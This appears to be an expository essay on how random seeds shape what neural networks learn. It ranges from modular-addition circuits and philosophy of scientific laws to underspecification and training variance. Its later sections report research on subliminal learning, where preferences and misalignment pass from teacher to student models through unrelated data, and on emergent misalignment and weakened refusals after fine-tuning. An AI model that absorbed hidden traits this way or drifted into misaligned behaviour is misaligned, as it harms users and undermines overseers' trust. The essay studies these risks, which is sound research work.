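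Researchers rarely train a large language model twice to see what changes. The largest PolyPythias models have 410 million weights because training larger ones would have taken too much computation, and the model with the four similar maps has 3 million. Another group trained ten copies of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model in 2024 but did not release them. The largest model in which Fu and colleagues could read digits from the embeddings has 671 billion weights, about 1,600 times as many as the largest PolyPythias model.

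Trends among the small models are only a limited guide to larger ones. Van der Wal and colleagues found that their probe measurements followed nearly the same course at all five sizes, with correlations of 0.94 or higher, which suggests that small models can stand in for somewhat larger ones. But the largest of the five sizes was the least regular, producing both outliers and varying widely in the timing of its training stages even among the remaining eight runs.

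Comparing models from different developers can partly replace repeated training, but only when the models agree. The eight models of Štefánik and colleagues were trained separately and differ in data and size. If they still share a set of frequencies, the seed is unlikely to have much influence on it. If their frequencies had differed, the cause could have been the seed or any of the other differences between the models. For large models, the available evidence can therefore show some of what the seed leaves unchanged, but very little of what it changes.

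## What kind of law could this be?

A claim such as "this training setup yields this algorithm class" holds only for some setups, may have exceptions, and leaves open which circles or attention heads a network will use. It does not look much like a law of physics, but many generalizations in psychology, economics and biology have the same features, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether to call them laws.

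### Many realizers, one generalization

A property is *multiply realizable* if things can have it by being in quite different physical states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be a brain state in a mammal, an electronic state in a computer and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial. The philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced the idea to the mind-body debate in 1967. He pointed out that anyone who equates pain with one physical state must find a state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they are in pain, and argued that there is none.

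Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, applied the idea to economics and other sciences. His main example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. People can pay with strings of wampum, dollar bills or signed cheques. Each payment is a physical event, but a physical description covering all of them would be "wildly disjunctive", a list of unrelated alternatives joined by "or". Fodor concluded that Gresham's law can be true even if no law of physics corresponds to it. He accepted that laws of this kind usually have exceptions.

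The five transformers of Nanda and colleagues resemble these payments, since they all add angles but use different circles. However, their realizers have much more in common than those of payments do. There are many possible sets of key frequencies, but one formula, the sum of cosines, describes how each set gives the right answer. So in modular addition we can derive the general statement from a lower-level description, which Fodor considered very unlikely in economics.

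### Jade and emeralds

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, used multiple realizability to argue against Fodor. A law should be *projectible*, meaning that seeing some cases should make us more confident about the next one. Kim's test case is "jade is green". The name "jade" covers two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we found that all the millions of green samples on record were jadeite. They would be good evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about nephrite, so they would not confirm that jade is green.

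Kim adds that without some restriction, claims would be too easy to confirm. For example, every network that adds with circles is an instance of "all networks trained on modular addition or on chess use circles". If these instances confirmed the whole sentence, they would also confirm that chess networks use circles, although none of them was trained on chess.

If pain is like jade, we can learn little from human pain about creatures whose brains work differently, and psychology breaks up into separate theories. *Emergence Unscathed* rejects this conclusion. Fodor answered Kim with a question that Loewer (2009) later used as a title, *Why is there anything except physics?* The question can be read as asking why things so different underneath should ever obey the same generalization, and the cosine formula explains this for networks that add.

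Kim accepts some lists of alternatives. For example, every emerald is either African or not, but African emeralds are still good evidence about the others because all emeralds are alike in the respects that matter. It is hard to say when realizers are alike enough. Kim defines two kinds as heterogeneous if together they do not form a kind, which gives us no independent way to check.

There is one for frequencies. When p is prime, renaming the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, and any finding that does not mention particular numbers must still hold afterwards. In the earlier example with p = 11, renaming turns the network with frequencies 1 and 3 into the one with 2 and 5. We can therefore project the right answer's lead from the first network to the second, but not the most likely mistake. We also can't project the lead to the network with frequencies 1 and 2, because no renaming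 turns either of the other pairs into this one. Whether frequencies are like emeralds or jade therefore depends on what we are predicting.

Rival rules for forming questions are much closer to jade, because no renaming turns the linear rule into the hierarchical one. Suppose we test twenty networks with perfect scores on ordinary questions, and all twenty follow the hierarchical rule on unfamiliar sentences. If the next network has learned the linear rule, the results from the first twenty are no evidence of how it will treat those sentences. Kim would advise describing the two groups separately, which seems right here.

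Even so, Kim's jade records were misleading because every sample came from one mineral, whereas randomly drawn seeds produce both kinds of network in proportion to their true shares. When 12 of 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT fell in the smaller basin, this was evidence that about 12 per cent of new copies would too, even though the two groups rely on different shortcuts. We can project these shares to new seeds only while the training setup stays the same.

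### A range instead of a law

*Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) argues that a generalization can explain without being a law. It has to be *invariant*, meaning it would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes. Invariance comes in degrees and allows exceptions. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight deforms it. The rule fails for heavy weights, but it still explains why two kilograms stretch the spring twice as far as one.

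Woodward therefore considers the all-or-nothing choice between law and accident misguided. On his account, we should ask which changes a regularity survives. The experiments on modular addition described so far cover a fairly wide range:

| What researchers changed | What happened to addition on a few circles |
|---|---|
| The seed | It appeared in five runs out of five |
| The modulus, from 113 to 109 or 53 | It remained, though p = 53 needed stronger weight decay |
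| The architecture, from a transformer to an MLP or recurrent network | It remained, with more circles in the MLPs |
| The learning rule | It remained under every rule that led to grokking; under four rules, networks only memorized |
| Weight decay, switched off | All frequencies survived, and the network failed to generalize |
| Attention, from learned to constant | The circles remained, but networks averaged points instead of multiplying them |
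| The number of layers, from one to four | The share of transformers with clearly circular codes fell from 34 to 6 per cent |

The last row shows the most serious limit. McCracken and colleagues found waves in deeper networks too, so the 6 per cent may partly reflect a strict definition of a circle, but nobody has shown that all the remaining networks use the same procedure. The row on attention shows that the range also depends on the level of description. After the change in that row, it is still true that the network uses circles, but no longer true that it multiplies points on them.

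Relations that involve chance can also be invariant. For example, the link between a frequency's initial strength and its survival held when Ding and colleagues intervened on the initial strength. We can therefore explain why one network kept a particular frequency, even though nobody could have predicted that from the training setup.

### Replaying the tape

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared evolution to a videotape that would end differently each time we replayed it. Beatty (1995) went further, arguing in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* that every generalization about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes an outcome of evolution that could have been different. If so, biology has no laws of its own.

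Beatty distinguishes a weaker and a stronger sense of contingency. In the weaker sense, the conditions that made a trait common can change, so the trait may become rare. In the stronger sense, evolution can lead to different outcomes from the same start and under the same selection pressures. This happens because mutations arise at random and different designs can solve a problem equally well. Orchids, for example, evolved many devices for luring or trapping insects, all of which achieve cross-fertilization. Sets of key frequencies are similarly interchangeable, since a network can get every answer right with any of them.

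Defenders of biological laws try to save them by adding conditions, such as the circumstances that favour a trait. Beatty warns against adding conditions from which the conclusion follows by logic or mathematics alone. The claim "Networks that generalize on modular addition use circles" avoids this problem, because a network could also generalize by ordinary addition, subtracting p when the sum is p or more.

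*Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them* argues, against Beatty, that biology has statistical laws. The distribution of training outcomes across seeds would be a law of this type if it held for every new batch of seeds.

In *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), Beatty separates two ideas that Gould had combined. An outcome is unpredictable if the same starting point can lead to different results. It is causally dependent on the past if different starting points lead to different results. A marble's resting place at the bottom of a bowl doesn't depend on its starting point, because it could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim. Whale anatomy does depend on the past, since whales still have small pelvic bones inherited from their four-legged ancestors.

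Lizards of the genus *Anolis* on four Caribbean islands show how much can recur despite different histories. No species lives on more than one island, but each island has the same four types of lizard, including a short-legged one that lives on twigs and a long-legged one that runs on trunks and the ground. Whether the islands had the same outcome therefore depends on whether we describe the lizards by species or by type.

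The closest biological counterpart to training with many seeds is Richard Lenski's experiment with the bacterium *E. coli*. It began in 1988 with twelve identical populations (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008, *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*). Their medium contained a limited amount of glucose, and also citrate, which they couldn't use as food. All twelve populations became fitter, but only one evolved the ability to use citrate. That took 15 years, and after 30 years it was still the only one (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*). If we treat the populations like seeds, one success in twelve is compatible with a true probability between 0.2 and 38 per cent. Even though all twelve became fitter, up to 22 per cent of such populations could be exceptions.

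Zachary Blount restarted the successful population from frozen samples taken at different points in its past. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* reports that in three separate replays, citrate users evolved much more often from later samples than from earlier ones. If the trait had needed only a single rare mutation, it would have been equally likely to evolve at any point, so something earlier in this population's history must have made it more likely. The populations had started out identical, so the first difference between them arose by chance, and the later outcome depended on it.

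Earlier steps matter only if they change the effect of later ones. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* argues that there is no meaningful contingency if each mutation has the same effect whatever came before it. The frequencies Ding and colleagues modeled affect one another in this way, but those in the simplified equations for a single neuron do not.

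### What a seed represents

In the runs of Nanda and colleagues, the seed acts only before training begins, so it affects the result only through the starting state. In most larger experiments, it also sets the order of the examples, which affects the network throughout training, much as mutations affect a population.

However, a computer calculates all these draws from the seed, so even the chance events during training are fixed in advance. The outcome is unpredictable in Beatty's sense to someone who knows only the training setup, but the setup and seed together fully determine it, apart from variation in the hardware. Beatty (2017) later argues that Gould had more in mind than sensitivity to small differences at the start, but a seeded training run without hardware variation has only that sensitivity.

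Gould regretted that nobody could replay the tape of life. Blount restarted evolution from frozen samples of the ancestors, but each replay brought new chance mutations. Engineers can repeat a training run exactly, including its chance events, if they control the order of operations on the processor as well as the random seed. Researchers can then change one weight, as Kwok and colleagues did, and attribute any later difference to that change.

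### Symmetry breaking

Physics offers a different way to explain an outcome that varies. In an idealized hot magnet, the atoms point in random directions. When the magnet cools below a certain temperature, they line up in one direction. The laws of physics treat all directions alike, so they cannot determine which one the atoms will take. The direction depends on a small imbalance at the start. Physicists call this *spontaneous symmetry breaking*.

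The laws of physics determine that a magnet will point in some direction and, because of the symmetry, that every direction is equally likely. The initial imbalance selects the direction, so magnets that point north and east both obey the same laws. The choice of frequency works the same way when p is prime. The renaming symmetry makes all frequencies equally likely, and the initial weights select a few.

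Symmetry is not enough unless small differences also grow. A round bowl is symmetric, but a marble settles at its centre wherever it starts. In training, feedback between a neuron's input and output waves makes small differences grow.

The comparison also helps explain the wide networks in which every frequency appears. Each neuron still settles on one frequency at random, but renaming leaves the full set of frequencies unchanged, so the network as a whole keeps the symmetry that each neuron breaks. Similarly, a piece of iron can have small regions magnetized in different directions that cancel out overall.

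Symmetry does not determine the relative odds of outcomes it does not connect. It cannot explain why a transformer keeps four circles instead of eight, or how often training leads to the linear rule. To explain these results, we need to know how training works in the particular setup.

### Does deep learning have laws?

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory with mathematical laws is emerging, and they call it *learning mechanics*. One of their examples is that a language model's test loss falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network. Another is that when a network is trained on all its examples at every step with learning rate η, the sharpest curvature of the loss rises until it reaches about 2/η, then stays near that value.

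These laws describe aggregate quantities, not algorithms, and the researchers caution that most aggregate quantities seem to follow no simple law. Their account of hyperparameters is more relevant here. They compare hyperparameters to a pipe's diameter and a fluid's speed, density and viscosity, from which engineers calculate the Reynolds number. Engineers can use that number to predict whether the flow will be smooth or turbulent, even if they cannot calculate the fluid's path. Similarly, attention rate and width seem to predict whether a network will learn the Clock or the Pizza, at least far from the boundary between the two.

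Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will become the physics of deep learning and that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the features and circuits inside networks, will become its biology. Regularities about algorithm classes would then belong to the biology, and Beatty thinks biology has no laws. Simon and colleagues also expect learning mechanics to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. Modular addition, which provides the best-understood regularity about algorithms, is both small and handcrafted, so it falls outside the area where they expect their laws to hold.

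Beatty's argument applies to only some of the findings about networks, because training is a mathematical procedure. We can prove from the setup that the frequencies are equally likely, so that finding belongs in his first category, with the generalizations of mathematics. Nobody has proved from the setup that a transformer with full attention will usually learn the Clock. That finding remains an empirical generalization, and Woodward's invariance describes it better than the idea of a strict law does, because it holds over a range of settings and has known exceptions.

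Multiple realizability fits addition on circles, and Kim's objection is weak there because we can state in advance which findings carry over from one set of frequencies to another. Symmetry breaking is the better concept for the choice of frequencies, since it also explains the odds. Rival rules and the two groups of BERT networks are cases of historical contingency, and researchers have to measure their odds again for each setup.

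Separately trained language models represented numbers with waves that had the same strongest frequencies, so these waves fit none of the descriptions in which chance selects the outcome. The frequencies are contingent only in Beatty's weaker sense, because they depend on conditions that could have been different, such as people writing numbers in base ten.

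## What can be predicted about a network nobody has examined?

Suppose someone repeats the main experiment of Nanda and colleagues with a new seed and shows us nothing of the result. The five networks described earlier still let us predict a good deal about the sixth:

| Question about the new network | Predictable from the training setup | Requires the network itself |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is it? | Close to 100 per cent on new questions | Almost nothing |
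| How does it add? | With angles on a few circles | Whether it is a rare exception |
| How many circles does it use? | Three to five | The exact number |
| Which parts does it depend on? | Its key frequencies | Which frequencies those are |
| Which mistake is it closest to making? | An answer at which most of its cosines are near their peak | How far off that answer is |

The fourth row matters to anyone who wants to change a network by removing parts. Deleting frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 would ruin the main network. But if all sets of frequencies were equally likely, a new network with four key frequencies would have none of these five in 68 per cent of runs, and deleting them would do it no harm. Of the four other networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with this setup, two share no frequency with the main one and two share one. A method for finding the parts is therefore much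 more likely to work on a new network than a list of parts. For example, we can measure which frequencies explain most of the variance in the new network's scores, and delete those.

Modular addition with p = 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so we can check a network on all of them. Most networks receive inputs that nobody can list in advance, and some of these will be unlike the training data.

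### Equal scores and different failures

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data of the familiar kind. One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic. In this model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the number of days that the person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

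β − 1/D.

Early case counts determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. This rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two pairs fit the early data equally well. But the first pair implies that about 30 per cent of the population will be ill at the peak, compared with less than 5 per cent for the second. If a program fits β and D by gradient descent, its starting value for D determines which pair it finds.

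D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in trained networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed, and then tested all the copies on corrupted versions of the test images:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
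| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The average loss of accuracy is a property of the training setup, and someone who had tested a few copies could predict it for the next one. A particular copy's accuracy on pixelated images is much harder to predict. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the copies score outside 17 to 22 per cent. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, and copies that did well on one corruption did not reliably do well on another.

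The researchers found similar differences in a system that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned ten copies that differed only in their random starting weights, and compared two of them closely. On photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, both copies' confidence matched their accuracy about equally well. On photographs from a fifth type, which neither copy had seen, one copy's confidence matched its accuracy much better than the other's.

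The team pretrained BERT with five different seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five networks with 20 different seeds. All 100 resulting networks judged the similarity of sentences about equally well. The team then tested whether each network treated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between these judgements and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.3 in some networks and as high as 0.7 in others. The pretraining seed accounted for part of the difference.

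### How much of the spread is real?

Two networks can get different test scores even when neither is better overall. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and tested every network on the same 10,000 images. The best and worst scores differed by 1.4 percentage points. He then split the test images in half. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, so their success on the first half was almost entirely luck.

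The explanation is that the copies made nearly independent mistakes. Suppose a fraction eᵢ of all copies gets image i wrong. If a mistake on one image makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely, the variance of the error rate on n test images is

(1/n²) Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ).

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary with a standard deviation of 0.033 points, less than a quarter of that on the test set.

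Independent mistakes also limit what we can predict about single inputs. In one test, 36.2 per cent of the copies classified one image correctly, and 60.7 per cent classified another correctly. Both figures are properties of the training setup, so we can use them as the probabilities that the next copy will classify each image correctly. The seed decides whether that copy gets the first image right, and knowing how it classified the second hardly helps us predict this.

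For tasks with only two possible answers, Jordan derived a simpler rule that the variance in accuracy between seeds is approximately the average error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. A classifier with an error rate of 5 per cent should therefore have a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.16 points on 10,000 test examples and 0.5 points on 1,000, even if all copies are equally good.

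The spread was not always luck. Jordan found real differences after short training runs and in the fine-tuning of the larger version of BERT:

| Setup | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated real standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 64 passes through the data | 0.149 points | 0.033 points |
| Image classifier, 4 passes | 0.56 points | 0.52 points |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
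| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

Unfamiliar inputs were the other exception. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Jordan does not know why the classifiers differ more on unfamiliar inputs.

His results and those of D'Amour and colleagues therefore agree. D'Amour's team found that the spread among their 50 copies was consistent with chance on ordinary images, but clearly larger than chance would produce on photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. The standard deviation measured on pixelated images, 2.4 points, is also far too large to be chance. With 50,000 test images and independent mistakes, chance could account for at most 0.18 points. Training several copies and keeping the one with the best score on ordinary inputs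 usually gains nothing, but choosing by a test on unfamiliar inputs can bring a real improvement.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Starting weights can also affect what a network learns later. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up a preference from data that never mention it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers. Then they fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it for its favourite animal. A student based on Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning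 and in up to 50.4 per cent afterwards.

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarizes it: under suitable conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's, provided both started from the same weights. A simplified version is easy to derive. Let J(x) be the table of derivatives that describes how the outputs for input x respond to each weight. Suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The outputs of teacher and student then differ by about J(x)Δ. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

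s = η J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ.

To see whether the student moves towards the teacher, we multiply this change by Δ:

s · Δ = η |J(x)Δ|².

The right-hand side is never negative, for any input x. Training on lists of numbers can therefore move the student towards a teacher with a preference for wolves. A student that starts from different weights has a different table of derivatives, so the product can be positive or negative.

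An example with two weights, u and v, shows the difference. Suppose a model's liking for cats is u + v, and the number it writes depends only on u. The teacher's training raises both weights by 0.1. A student with the same start matches the teacher's numbers by raising u by 0.1, which also raises its liking for cats by 0.1. In another student, the number depends on u − 2v. The smallest change that raises this quantity by 0.1 adds 0.02 to u and subtracts 0.04 from v, which lowers this student's liking for cats by 0.02.

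*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) gives a similar argument for a network with two sets of outputs that share hidden layers. In an idealized single step, training the student only on the teacher's irrelevant outputs also reduces the student's error on the real task, although the student never sees a correct answer.

The theorem gives a reason why a shared start helps, but it does not show that one is necessary. Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between independently initialized models, and later results are mixed. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count letters with 97.6 per cent accuracy. Training on its answers to unrelated questions made a student based on the same model better at counting. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, reached 9.5 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for a control. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026)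 used a million lists of numbers written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. Qwen students named the cat in 57 to 80 per cent of their answers. A Llama student did so in only a few per cent, though this was up from none in 1,000 answers before training.

The models in these comparisons differ in much more than their seed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied the shared properties separately and found that transfer does not require models to have the same starting weights, data order, training text, size or architecture. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) had argued that shared starting weights are required, because only networks that begin alike would connect the same preference with the same shift in the numbers. The newer result counts against a strict requirement, and shared starting weights are better understood as one thing that makes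 transfer stronger.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests why transfer between models is weaker. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity to produce a trait. For ten traits, adding the vector helped a model predict text it had written under the trait's influence, but helped less reliably with another model's text. Part of each vector therefore seems to be specific to one model.

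The effect also depends on details of the fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer without LoRA, so the effect is probably not just an artifact of LoRA, although that paper's models had no chat training. Nief and colleagues also found that the student's preference for wolves fell from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent when they removed the standard instruction that had preceded every training example. The seed used to generate the teacher's lists mattered much more than the seed used to train the student.

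Misaligned behaviour can pass between models in the same way. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, had a student model write its own answers to harmless questions, while a teacher that began as the same model supplied only the probability of each token. The student still became misaligned, and more strongly than when it trained on answers written by the teacher. Someone who knew that the two models shared an origin could at least suspect this risk, which reading the training text would not reveal.

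### How much does unwanted behaviour vary between seeds?

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it behave badly in general. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested 12 open models with two seeds each. They fine-tuned every model once on insecure and once on secure code, had another language model rate its completions of 240 unfinished sentences from 0 to 10, and subtracted one average from the other. Five models showed a clear effect with at least one seed:

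| Model | Loss of alignment, seed 100 | Loss of alignment, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The results support the conclusion that the strength of the effect can differ considerably between two runs. They don't establish Schreiber and Goldstein's stronger conclusion that only two of the 12 models show the effect consistently, because an effect that is significant for one seed and not for the other may be equally large in both. For example, Llama's 0.99 and Qwen3-235B's 1.02 are almost the same, but only the latter is significant.

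All five models lost more alignment with seed 200. If the two seeds were equivalent, the same seed would produce the larger loss in all five models about once in 16 such comparisons, so this may be coincidence. But if each seed gave every model the same order of examples, the order from seed 200 may have been more harmful, and two seeds are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The seed also affected when the misbehaviour appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved copy of each model that showed no significant loss of alignment. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 of about 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. By then, the first run had learned 96.6 per cent of the coding task and the second 75.1 per cent. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it was step 8 with both seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early to avoid the problem, but a stopping point that is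 safe with one seed may be too late with another.

Some of the risk of losing alignment can be predicted from the setup. Larger models lost more alignment, with a correlation of 0.67, which accounts for about 45 per cent of the variance between models. Only models above 200 billion weights lost alignment with both seeds.

Harmful answers can also increase after fine-tuning on harmless data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two general collections of instructions, with five seeds for each combination. They measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each copy fulfilled. The share rose substantially in every combination, but the size of the increase varied between copies. In the most extreme case, one copy of a Llama model fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests and another 82 per cent.

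Jordan's distinction applies here too. If the five copies were equally harmful and fulfilled each request with the same probability of about 78 per cent, a gap of nine points between the highest and lowest rates would occur in roughly one setting in a hundred. Fraser and colleagues examined 40 settings (two models, two collections, five lengths of training and two ways of generating answers), so the largest gap they found could be partly due to chance. However, this calculation exaggerates the role of chance, because the probability of fulfilment varies between real requests, and a model will refuse some of them almost every time. The gap therefore suggests, but does not establish, that one seed produced a more dangerous model.

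Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for separate valleys like those found among copies of BERT. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. If training could end in a harmless valley, some run should have learned the advice at least as well as another while staying clearly better aligned. They found no such run, and the apparent gaps in alignment shrank as they added test questions. Because they varied the schedule and not the seed, this is only indirect evidence that the seed rarely leads to a harmless solution.

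The training data may matter more than the seed. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misalignment appeared or disappeared depending on seemingly minor properties of the training examples. Those properties are part of the setup, but the resulting differences will look random to someone predicting the outcome from a rough description of the data, such as "insecure code".

### Training and testing more than one copy

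*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. But to be credible, a claimed improvement has to exceed the spread in results among reruns of the unchanged training setup. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* compares this spread to the precision of a ruler.

The number of runs needed to show an improvement depends on its size. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s, and we want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, each recipe needs about

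16(s/d)²

runs. With s at 2 points, a difference of 4 points takes about four runs per recipe, and a difference of 1 point takes 64.

Researchers should publish the result of every run, because an average can describe a network that no seed produces. They should also check whether the runs fall into groups. The 100 BERT networks fell into two basins, one with 88 copies and the other with 12. Someone who trained only five copies would have had a 53 per cent chance of missing the smaller group, compared with 4 per cent for someone who trained 25.

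A plot of the scores may not reveal the groups even with many runs. When two equally large groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the combined curve has two peaks only if their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. It helps to use a test on which the possible rules give different answers, and to look inside the networks. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten seeds at each of five model sizes and finds that abilities appeared suddenly when a network learned the attention pattern that the task requires, so checking for the pattern could sort the runs more sharply than their scores do. Two groups are most likely near the size at which an ability first appears. Zhao and colleagues argue that a model of this size has too little capacity for everything in its data, and that different abilities compete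 for that capacity.

A single score can also hide differences in the type of misbehaviour. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight types of misbehaviour in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Some models had similar overall rates but very different mixes of types. Models trained with different seeds could differ in the same way, so a comparison between them should record each type separately.

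If researchers find a procedure in one network, it is a reasonable hypothesis that another network trained with the same setup but a different seed uses it too. They should still search the new network for the attention heads or frequencies that carry out the procedure. They can then test the hypothesis by removing the parts they find and checking whether the predicted failures follow.

### A system trained once

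Companies usually train a large model once and release that copy, so the bound on exceptions has to come from a single run. If that run is well behaved, we can say with 95 per cent confidence only that no more than 95 per cent of runs would be exceptions. Lowering that limit to below 5 per cent would take 59 runs, all well behaved. Evidence from smaller or similar models can justify more confidence, but only if we have reason to think the large model resembles them.

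One could object that this is the wrong question, because users deal with only one trained network. *Training variance and performance evaluation of neural networks in speech* (2016) describes training as drawing one sample from a distribution of models that the setup determines. Every server runs the same sampled weights, and engineers can test them repeatedly, inspect them and correct the faults they find. If this model is safe, it doesn't matter to its users that another seed would have produced a dangerous one.

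For the deployed model, the objection is largely right. If it answers 3,000 test questions, drawn at random from those users ask, without a failure, the same formula gives a failure rate below 0.1 per cent on such questions. This is strong evidence about one network, and no number of additional seeds would improve it much. It doesn't extend to the kinds of questions that the testers left out, which are the inputs on which copies with equal scores differ most.

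The company's 3,000 tests also provide little information about its next model. If the company retrains from scratch, even with the same setup, it draws a new sample, and the tests all come from a single earlier run. The company can expect similar accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it has to measure again how the model behaves on unfamiliar ones and which parts produce that behaviour.

A successor fine-tuned from the deployed weights is easier to predict, because the two models share a starting point. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity in response to test questions before fine-tuning, and used it to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20 and 50 per cent of the variance between questions. But they needed some of the fine-tuned model's own scores to fit the predictions. Their method can help find the questions on which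 a new model is likely to misbehave, but only after someone has tested that model.
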